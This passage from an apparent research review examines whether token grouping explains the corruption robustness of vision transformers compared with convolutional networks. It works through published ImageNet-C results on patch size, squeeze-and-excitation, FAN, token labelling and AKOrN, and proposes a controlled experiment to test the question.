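Simple averaging might explain this. A filter in the first layer combines 16 pixel positions with 4-pixel patches, 49 in the ordinary 7 × 7 convolution, 64 with 8-pixel patches and 256 with 16-pixel patches. In three of the four designs, robustness follows exactly this order. A filter that weighted every pixel equally would reduce independent noise by a factor of 4 with the smallest patches and 16 with the largest. Learned filters are not plain averages, but larger ones can cancel more noise before the first nonlinear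 step.

The benefit of 16-pixel patches doesn't come from the coarse grid alone, though they leave the network with only 14 × 14 positions from the start. Wang and colleagues tested a stem of four 3 × 3 convolutions that each halve the resolution, which produces an equally coarse grid. The errors were 48.4, 46.2, 48.4 and 49.0, much higher than those of the same designs with 16-pixel patches. This result is consistent with the averaging account, since the first filters in that stem cover only nine pixels.

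Scores for each type of corruption would test the idea further, because averaging pixels should help much more with noise than with fog. Wang and colleagues report only the average over all corruptions.

If patch size matters this much, it complicates Zhou and colleagues' view that Swin-T is less robust because its local windows hinder grouping. Swin-T also uses 4-pixel patches, while DeiT-S uses 16-pixel ones. The convolutional networks did 4.8 to 6.9 points worse with 4-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones. Swin-T is 5.6 points behind DeiT-S in the comparison by Wang and colleagues (48.4 against 42.8), so patch size could account for the entire difference. But ConvNeXt-T scored 41.6 with 4-pixel patches, slightly better than DeiT-S, so a network with small patches can still be robust.

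### Fixed weights instead of learned similarity

On a 14 × 14 grid, an 11 × 11 filter reaches most of the image in a single layer, much as self-attention does. But its weights are fixed, so it can't weight patches by how similar they look, which is the operation the grouping explanation depends on.

Up-Inverted-DW is close to a transformer with convolution in place of self-attention. Each block first mixes positions within each channel, then increases and reduces the number of channels. It was the most robust of the small networks, with an error of 40.9. If weighting patches by similarity were the main source of robustness, this network should have done clearly worse than DeiT-S.

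This network still differs from a transformer in ways that could hide a benefit from attention, such as the type of normalization and a lower resolution in the last stage. A stricter experiment would start from a DeiT-S training recipe, change only the mixing step, and report results for each corruption separately.

Removing activation and normalization layers helped less, and the result depended on which layers were kept. Keeping one of each in the best positions lowered the error by 0.7 to 2.9 points, but keeping the wrong activation layer in Up-Inverted-DW raised the error from 47.9 to 65.0 and cut clean accuracy to 67.8%. The effects of the changes are also not additive. Down-Inverted-DW had its lowest error (40.7) with patches and fewer layers, and enlarging its filters as well raised the error to 41.6.

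Bai and colleagues had found that a ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S stayed far less robust than its teacher, and they took this as evidence that the robustness came from the transformer's architecture. Wang and colleagues repeated the distillation with the improved convolutional networks, which scored between 41.0 and 42.4 with DeiT-S as their teacher, about the same as without one. So architecture does affect robustness, but attention need not be the reason.

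At a larger scale, three of the four designs scored 35.1 to 35.6 and the fourth scored 38.8, compared with 37.9 for DeiT-B. These networks used ConvNeXt's training recipe, so this comparison is less even than the one at the smaller scale.

The improved convolutional networks still trailed DeiT-S on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs. They labelled 11.8% to 14.0% correctly, compared with 19.9% for DeiT-S. With larger input images, the gap narrowed to between 1.3 and 4.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual, which would make coarse patches a handicap. Self-attention may still have an advantage on such photographs, but ImageNet-A does not test robustness to noise or fog.

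### Plain error and the ResNet-50 baseline

To compare these results with the SE experiment, readers need to know how the ImageNet-C figures were calculated. Wang and colleagues report percentages but don't say whether they divided the error rates by AlexNet's. They follow the setup of Bai and colleagues, whose figures are labeled mCE but are probably plain average error.

Other evidence also suggests that these scores are error rates rather than mCE. A description of the code published by Bai and colleagues refers to an "error rate" over the noise, blur, weather and digital categories. The survey of corruption robustness by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues lists one patch network's score of 43.8 under error rate and leaves its mCE blank.

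The sizes of the numbers are also consistent with ConvNeXt-T's 41.6 being a plain error rather than an mCE. The AlexNet errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for each corruption average 78.9%, and dividing a plain error by this average gives an approximate mCE. For ConvNeXt-T the result is 52.7, close to the 53.2 that Zhou and colleagues report in one of their tables. If 41.6 were already an mCE, ConvNeXt-T would beat the largest FAN trained on the same data.

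The ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline therefore labels 48.8% of corrupted images correctly. The corresponding network in the SE experiment scored 43.9%, although its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Other versions of ResNet-50 with modern training differ as well:

| ResNet-50 without SE | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, SE experiment | 79.0% | 43.9% |
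| Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, survey | 80.1% | 46.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 78.4% | 48.8% |
| Bai and colleagues, 300 epochs | 78.1% | 49.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, main comparison | 79.0% | 50.6% |

The first and last rows come from the same paper and have the same clean accuracy, yet they are 6.7 points apart. That is more than the 6.2 points SE added. (It is possible that the last row includes some other change, but Zhou and colleagues describe it only as a reproduction with the same training and augmentation.)

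Different sets of corruptions may explain part of this. The detailed scores behind the main comparison omit two of the standard 15 corruptions and cover 16 types in total, including changes in colour saturation, which are fairly harmless. But those 16 scores average 47.5% for ResNet-50, not the reported 50.6%, so there is probably also an error.

The conclusion about SE depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 48.8%, a ResNet-50 with SE at 50.1% would close only 14% of the gap to ViT-S*, instead of 44%. With a baseline of 50.6%, it would close none of the gap. But these calculations mix separate experiments. The networks within the SE experiment presumably shared their training and evaluation, so the gain of 6.2 points may well be real. It is also much larger than the variation between training runs that Wang and colleagues measured.

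Bai and colleagues found that the transformer's optimizer made a ResNet-50 less robust. If the training recipe suited the plain ResNet-50 badly in this experiment and SE made the network easier to train, part of any real gain from SE would come from compensating for the recipe. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer* criticizes comparisons that make training as similar as possible even when this lowers one family's performance. It also points out that researchers tend to credit self-attention for a transformer's advantage because it is the most prominent difference.

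This problem is less likely to affect the results for networks without attention. Wang and colleagues started from a stronger ResNet-50 and mainly compared their networks with DeiT-S, whose error of 42.8 matches the earlier figure from Bai and colleagues.

### Cleaner tests of channel attention

Comparisons between published networks give only weak evidence about SE, because the networks differ in too many other ways. EfficientNets are convolutional networks with SE blocks. In the survey, EfficientNet-B4 labels 53.7% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 46.4% for ResNet-50, despite having fewer parameters and slightly lower clean accuracy. But the smaller EfficientNet-B2 reaches only 47.0%, and ConvNeXt-T, which has no SE, reaches 56.4%.

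RegNetX and RegNetY would make a better pair because these two families of convolutional networks come from the same design study and differ mainly in that RegNetY has SE blocks. One could evaluate on ImageNet-C existing versions that match in training and computation, without training new ones. One could also remove the channel-rescaling layer from ConvNeXt V2, retrain the network without masked autoencoding and measure the change.

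ResNet-50 still lacks a repeated comparison of a plain network, one with SE, and one widened to match the SE network's parameter count, each trained with a recipe tuned for it. Separate scores for noise and fog would be especially useful because fog and low contrast shift channel averages across the whole image. SE can detect and partly correct this shift, but averaging within groups can't. A large gain from SE on fog would therefore suggest channel reweighting rather than grouping as the explanation.

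SE has had mixed results against adversarial attacks, which test a different kind of robustness. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that SE raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under attack from 30.6% to 32.6% on ImageNet, but earlier work had found that it hurt adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues also preferred overlapping convolutional stems to patches, whereas Wang and colleagues found the opposite for corruptions.

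### Do the improved networks group tokens?

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured grouping in their improved convolutional networks. Zhou and colleagues counted eigenvalues only for ViT-S and FAN-S. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy and error, but not how similar the features of different patches become.

This leaves two interpretations of the match with DeiT-S. The convolutional networks may also form groups, since several layers with fixed weights can still give patches of the same object similar features. Grouping could then still be part of the explanation, but it wouldn't require self-attention. Alternatively, the convolutional networks may form weaker groups and still resist corruption, in which case a network doesn't need strong grouping to be as robust as DeiT-S.

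ConvNeXt weakly supports the second reading. A supervised ConvNeXt scored about ten points below a supervised ViT on the two-dot object task, yet ConvNeXt-T is about as robust as DeiT-S. However, the grouping scores come from larger networks than the robustness scores. A much better test would measure the similarity between patches inside and outside an object for Up-Inverted-DW and DeiT-S, using the same clean and corrupted photographs.

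## Testing whether grouping causes robustness

Measuring grouping in more networks would show whether grouping and robustness are correlated, but not whether one causes the other. To show that grouping causes robustness, researchers would have to change how strongly a network's tokens group, keep everything else the same, and find that accuracy on corrupted images changes too. They would also have to show that the change in grouping caused the change in accuracy, because almost any method of strengthening grouping has other effects.

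Suppose a new training loss tightens the groups and raises accuracy on ImageNet-C from 58% to 62%. If loosening the groups inside the trained network brings accuracy back down to 58%, the gain depended on the grouping. If accuracy falls only to 61%, the training loss produced most of the gain in some other way.

Several published methods strengthen grouping, or plausibly do, but none comes with all of this evidence.

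### What else differs between FAN and its baselines

Zhou and colleagues designed FAN to strengthen grouping, and its eigenvalue count fell faster than an ordinary transformer's. But FAN-S-ViT differs from DeiT-S in more than channel attention.

| | DeiT-S | FAN-S-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 22M | 28.3M |
| Operations per image | 4.6 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Channel attention | No | Yes |
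| Depthwise convolution in the MLP | No | Yes |
| Class-attention blocks at the end | No | Two |
| Learned scaling of the residual path | No | Yes |

The depthwise convolution mixes each channel across neighbouring patches. Class attention uses a separate token to collect information from the final patch tokens before the network predicts a label. Either could improve robustness without changing the groups. The convolution could average out noise across neighbouring patches, and class attention could give less weight to badly damaged ones.

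Size alone probably explains little of FAN's lead. DeiT-B has four times as many parameters as DeiT-S and scores 62.7% on ImageNet-C instead of 58.1%, a gain of about 2.3 points per doubling of parameters. At that rate, going from DeiT-S's 22 million parameters to FAN-S-ViT's 28.3 million would add 0.8 points, but FAN-S-ViT leads DeiT-S by 6.4. More than half of the extra parameters are probably in the class-attention blocks, since two standard blocks with 384 channels contain about 3.5 million.

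These differences affect some comparisons more than others:

- The comparisons with published classifiers such as DeiT-S are the most exposed. Zhou and colleagues write that they add the convolution when comparing FAN with other state-of-the-art methods, and class attention for image classification.
- The comparison between kinds of channel attention may be affected too. The version with efficient channel attention (ECA) has the same mCE as the main FAN-S-ViT (47.7), so it is probably the same network, convolution included. If the other versions lack the convolution, part of ECA's lead comes from it.
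- In the Gaussian noise experiment, a convolution in FAN-S could help explain why noise faded faster there than in ViT-S.
- In segmentation, the comparison with SegFormer is fairer in this respect, because SegFormer also has a depthwise convolution in its MLP.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would test whether channel attention causes robustness, not whether grouping does. Squeeze-and-excitation appears to make ResNet-50 more robust by reweighting channels, and FAN's channel attention could work the same way, with tighter groups as a side effect.

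### The argument from Swin

Swin-T seems a more relevant comparison, because its 7 × 7-token windows limit which tokens can group. Zhou and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy on ImageNet-C (55.4%, against 58.1% for DeiT-S) to these windows, since the softmax must give some token more weight even when a window contains nothing important.

However, softmax weights also sum to one when attention covers the whole image. If attention groups similar tokens, a sky token in DeiT-S puts most of its weight on other sky tokens, and in a window full of sky, all of the weight goes to sky tokens. Averaging 49 such tokens evenly would still reduce independent noise by a factor of seven. The window harms grouping mainly when it separates parts of the same object.

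Swin-T's attention also becomes less local in later stages. Its windows shift between blocks, and each window covers more of the image as the network merges patches. A window covers a quarter of a standard image in the third stage, which contains half of the 12 blocks, and the whole image in the last stage. Zhou and colleagues found that clusters in FAN emerge mainly in the later stages, where Swin's windows restrict attention least.

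ConvNeXt-T makes it harder to argue that Swin-T is weak because of its short reach. Like Swin-T, it starts from 4-pixel patches, has four stages and mixes 7 × 7 neighbourhoods in each layer. If short reach were the cause, ConvNeXt-T should be weak too, but it scores 59.1% without using attention.

One could reply that a convolution has no softmax, so it doesn't have to select an unimportant token. If that is right, Swin-T's low score comes from using softmax in small windows and is not evidence that global grouping protects DeiT-S. FAN-Swin's result also weakens the case for global grouping. It keeps the local windows, adds channel attention and scores 59.4%, slightly above an ordinary transformer with global attention.

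The segmentation results are the strongest evidence for the argument. On corrupted street scenes, a network built on DeiT-S scored 55.4%, compared with 54.2% for ConvNeXt-T and 47.3% for Swin-T, although it had the lowest score of the three on clean scenes. The lead over ConvNeXt-T is small but in the direction Zhou and colleagues predict.

A better test would be to train Swin-T with several window sizes while keeping its patches, stages and training recipe fixed. If larger windows produced both stronger object groups and higher accuracy under noise, that would support the argument that grouping causes robustness.

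### Grouping scores and robustness scores

If grouping were the main source of robustness, networks that group better should also keep more of their accuracy when images are corrupted. The two-dot scores from Adeli and colleagues measure object grouping, and ImageNet-C scores exist for similar networks.

| Network | Two-dot score | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
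| MAE ViT-B | 80.7% | 83.6% | about 59% | 51.7 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 70.6% | 81.8% | 62.7% | – |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-B | 60.0% | 83.8% | 63.0% | 46.8 |

The network with the best grouping score is the least robust. The supervised ViT-B scores more than ten points higher than ConvNeXt-B on the dot task, but the two are almost equally accurate on corrupted images.

Zhou and colleagues report only the mCE for MAE, so the 59% robustness figure is an estimate based on AlexNet's average error of 78.9%. The same conversion gives 63.1% for ConvNeXt-B, so it seems accurate enough. Zhou and colleagues give both 61.7% and 63.6% for ConvNeXt-B. The lower figure is identical to their score for ConvNeXt-S and may be a copying error. Zhao and colleagues list 63.0%.

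The table is weak evidence against the grouping explanation because its two columns come from different checkpoints. Adeli and colleagues measured grouping in a ViT-B trained with the newer DeiT III recipe, while the robustness score belongs to DeiT-B. The mismatch is larger for the MAE network, whose grouping score comes from frozen features and whose robustness score comes from weights fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. In another study, fine-tuning made MAE networks less sensitive to layout, so the fine-tuned network may group no better than a supervised one. Without the MAE row, two networks remain, and the ViT retains slightly more of its clean accuracy than the other (76.7% against 75.2%).

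Other pairs of scores support the grouping explanation. ConvNeXt-B has a higher dot score (67.4%) and a lower mCE (43.1) when it is pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection. The DINO family also leads on both measures, although the networks with its best ImageNet-C scores are much larger than the ones tested on the dot task. In both cases the extra training data could have improved grouping and robustness separately.

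### Token labels

Self-emerging token labelling, the method that Zhao and colleagues used to improve FAN, comes closer to an intervention. With n patches, the loss for the network that learns from the patch labels (the student) is

L = H(class token, image label) + (1/n) Σᵢ H(tokenᵢ, labelᵢ)

where H is the usual classification loss and labelᵢ is the class that an already trained FAN, the labeller, assigns to patch i.

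| Student | ImageNet-C without token labels | Labels from a FAN of the same size | Labels from a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 64.7% | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 66.4% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| FAN-L-Hybrid | 68.3% | 68.8% | 68.3% |

The explanation most favourable to grouping is that the labels sharpen the student's groups and the sharper groups filter out corruption. The two larger students gained more from a FAN's labels than from a convolutional labeller's, even though the convolutional labeller was larger (more than 400 million parameters) and more accurate. This supports the explanation a little, but the small student had no such extra gain.

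A simpler explanation is that Zhao and colleagues trained the student directly to ignore distortions. They gave the labeller an image they had only flipped, rotated or otherwise moved, and gave the student a version with altered colours, erased areas and blended content. The student therefore learned to give each patch the same class despite the distortion. This could improve robustness without making tokens more alike.

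When the labeller's own images had altered colours and erased areas, the small student scored 63.5%, worse than with no token labels. With every distortion applied to the labeller's images, the student scored 64.9%. These results show that label quality matters, but better labels could help through either route. Zhao and colleagues show pictures of the labeller's patch classes but don't report how similar the student's tokens become.

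Zhao and colleagues also trained for 350 epochs, whereas the original FAN recipe used 300. Their baseline scores match the ones published in 2022. A gain of 0.5 to 1.8 points is small enough for the difference in training length to matter.

Results for LV-ViT-S, an ordinary transformer trained with token labels from a convolutional network, also hint that token labels don't make robust groups. LV-ViT-S scores 83.3% on clean images and 59.7% on corrupted ones, compared with 79.9% and 58.1% for DeiT-S. It makes 17% fewer errors than DeiT-S on clean images but only 4% fewer on corrupted ones. If token labels made robust groups, one would expect the larger improvement on corrupted images, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

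### Neurons that synchronize

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) built grouping into the neurons themselves in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, which introduced networks called AKOrN. Their motivation resembles the FAN explanation, since they also link grouping to compression and an information bottleneck. Each neuron is a vector xᵢ of length one, and the network updates it repeatedly:

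xᵢ ← normalize[xᵢ + γ(Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ))]

Here cᵢ carries information from the image, Ωᵢ makes the neuron rotate on its own, and Jᵢⱼ sets how neuron j pulls on neuron i. Proj keeps only the part of the pull at right angles to xᵢ, and γ is the step size. If two neurons point 60° apart and attract each other with strength 1, one step with γ = 0.5 and no other influence brings them to about 13° apart. If they repel, they move apart. In this way, neurons that respond to the same object can come to point in the same direction.

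AKOrN improves object grouping. Miyato and colleagues clustered the network's features without using labels, then compared the clusters with annotated objects. AKOrN outperformed comparable networks without the synchronizing updates on all of their synthetic datasets, and it outperformed earlier self-supervised transformers such as DINO and MAE on real photographs.

They tested corruption robustness on CIFAR-10, with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C.

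| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 81.5% | 86% |
| ViT | 91.4% | 81.0% | 89% |
| AKOrN with convolution | 88.9% | 83.0% | 93% |
| AKOrN with convolution, then attention | 91.2% | 86.4% | 95% |

Among the interventions, the AKOrN with attention gives the strongest support for the grouping explanation. It has almost the same clean accuracy as the ViT but makes 28% fewer errors on corrupted images.

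But synchronization is only one of the things that changed. The vectors have a fixed length, so a corruption that only weakens a neuron's response can't shrink them. The network also repeats its updates several times in each layer. The vectors seem to start in random directions, since Miyato and colleagues had to use a version of their adversarial attack that averages over randomness. An experiment with bottleneck-trained ResNets found that random features can improve corruption robustness on their own.

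AKOrN also withstood adversarial attacks better than the ViT. It classified 52% of attacked images correctly with attention and 59% without it, while the ViT classified none correctly. Transformers' advantage on noise and fog does not extend to such attacks, so AKOrN is probably robust for a different or additional reason. Miyato and colleagues describe the network as heavily regularized.

Adding attention to AKOrN improved object grouping and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.4 points. However, it reduced errors by about the same proportion on clean images (21%) as on corrupted ones (20%), so the stronger grouping doesn't seem to give any extra protection against corruption.

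Miyato and colleagues tested robustness in networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, but they tested object grouping in different networks, trained without labels on other datasets. One could measure both grouping and robustness in the same network, then compare it with a version that has fixed-length vectors and repeated updates but no coupling between neurons. A high robustness score does not by itself indicate synchronization, because a method based on compressing networks reaches 92.8% on the same corrupted images without oscillating neurons.

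### Networks built on clustering

If grouping is what makes a classifier robust, networks that consist mainly of clustering steps should be the most robust. Published results don't show whether they are, because researchers have mostly tested these networks on clean images.

*CLUENet* (2025) compares small networks on CIFAR-100. Two clustering networks, CoC and FEC, reach 71.9% and 69.7% accuracy, against 69.8% for a ResNet and 56.9% for a ViT. So clustering networks can classify well on a small dataset, at least on clean images.

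The Perceptual Group Tokenizer, which Deng and colleagues built from grouping steps alone, would be especially useful for testing robustness because its number of groups can be changed after training. One could run the same trained network on ImageNet-C with few groups and with many. If grouping filters out noise, some number of groups should improve accuracy more on noisy images than on clean ones. The comparison with clean images is needed because using fewer groups also reduces computation and detail.

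### Robustness from the first layers

Two papers from 2026 show that corruption robustness can improve by a few points without changing the architecture. Neither measures token grouping, but both are relevant to interpreting gains of that size.

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues ranked the first-layer filters of a ResNet-18 by how much their output changed under corruption. They kept either the most stable half or the least stable half, set the rest to zero and retrained only a linear classifier. The network with the stable filters lost less accuracy under corruption. This experiment directly manipulated a proposed cause of robustness, and the grouping explanation still lacks a test of this kind.

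Their full method, which selects stable filters early in training, lowered mCE by 4.3 points for ResNet-50 and 2.9 for ConvNeXt-B, while clean accuracy fell by about one point in each. ViT-Tiny barely changed on corrupted images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet (76.2 to 76.1). This could be because attention already protects transformers, as the grouping explanation suggests, or because a ViT's first layer consists of large patch filters, which may already average away much of the noise that the method targets.

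Yang and colleagues also compared each feature's response to clean and corrupted versions of the same photograph, a comparison missing from the Gaussian noise experiment. In ResNet-18, the share of stable features fell with depth for both Gaussian noise and fog. The grouping explanation predicts that this share should rise with depth in the middle blocks of DeiT-S.

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed the timing of training instead. They froze the early layers of a ResNet-50 partway through training, which raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting those layers to an earlier state and then training them very slowly raised it to 43.1%. These gains are similar to the 3.7 points that channel self-attention added to an ordinary transformer.

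The strongest argument for grouping is that more stable early features could let later layers form better groups. EfficientFormer-L1 would fit this explanation, since it uses attention only in its late layers and freezing its early layers lowered its mCE on the 100-class subset from 73.7 to 68.0. But ResNet-50, which has no attention, also improved. Yang and colleagues found that their interventions reduced errors mostly at middle and high spatial frequencies, which suggests that the networks relied less on fine detail. They also report tighter clusters, but of whole images rather than patches within an image.

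### An experiment that could settle the question

The Gram loss is the best available tool for changing grouping because it left clean accuracy about the same. A quick first test would run the four networks that Adeli and colleagues retrained with this loss on ImageNet-C and compare them with the versions retrained without it. The test should include the ViTs that learned to imitate only DINOv3's summary of the whole image, since DINOv3 is very robust and could pass on some robustness along with its grouping.

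A null result would not be conclusive, because Adeli and colleagues retrained only the last block, while Zhou and colleagues place the filtering in the middle blocks. A full experiment would apply the loss in the middle blocks and train four versions each of DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T. All four versions of an architecture would start from the same weights, and none would be trained on corrupted images.

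| Version | Which patches the loss makes similar | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Reference |
| Object groups | Patches of the same object | Tests stronger object grouping |
| Tile groups | Patches in the same fixed rectangle, whatever it shows | Tests whether any local averaging is enough |
| Weak groups | None, and it makes patches of the same object less similar | Tests whether robustness falls with grouping |

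The tiles should match the objects in typical number and size, so that both versions compress the tokens to a similar degree. The object groups could come from annotated outlines instead of DINOv3, which would rule out the teacher as a source of robustness.

To find out whether any gain runs through the grouping, one can then adjust the groups inside a trained network without changing its weights. For each token zᵢ in a middle block, let m be the average of all tokens on the same object, and replace the token with

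zᵢ′ = m + s(zᵢ − m)

Setting s below 1 moves an object's tokens closer together, and setting it above 1 moves them apart, without changing their average. If the object-group version's gain comes from its tighter groups, raising s above 1 until those groups are as loose as the baseline's should remove the gain. Doing the same with random groups of equal size would show how much accuracy falls simply because the tokens have changed.

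The same adjustment gives a prediction for each type of corruption. With 20 tokens in a group and s = 0.5, the variance of independent noise in each token falls to 29%, while a shift shared by all 20, as in fog, is unchanged. Results therefore need to be reported separately for each corruption. In earlier work on ImageNet-C, the standard deviation across training runs of the same network was 0.2 to 0.6 points, so five runs per version should be enough to detect a difference of about one point.

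If the object-group version of DeiT-S gains several points on noise and little on fog, and loses the gain when s loosens its groups, then grouping would be a cause of robustness. If the tile groups do equally well, the benefit comes from averaging, whether or not the groups follow objects. Grouping would explain why transformers beat older convolutional networks only if the weak-group DeiT-S also lost much of its lead over ResNet-50.
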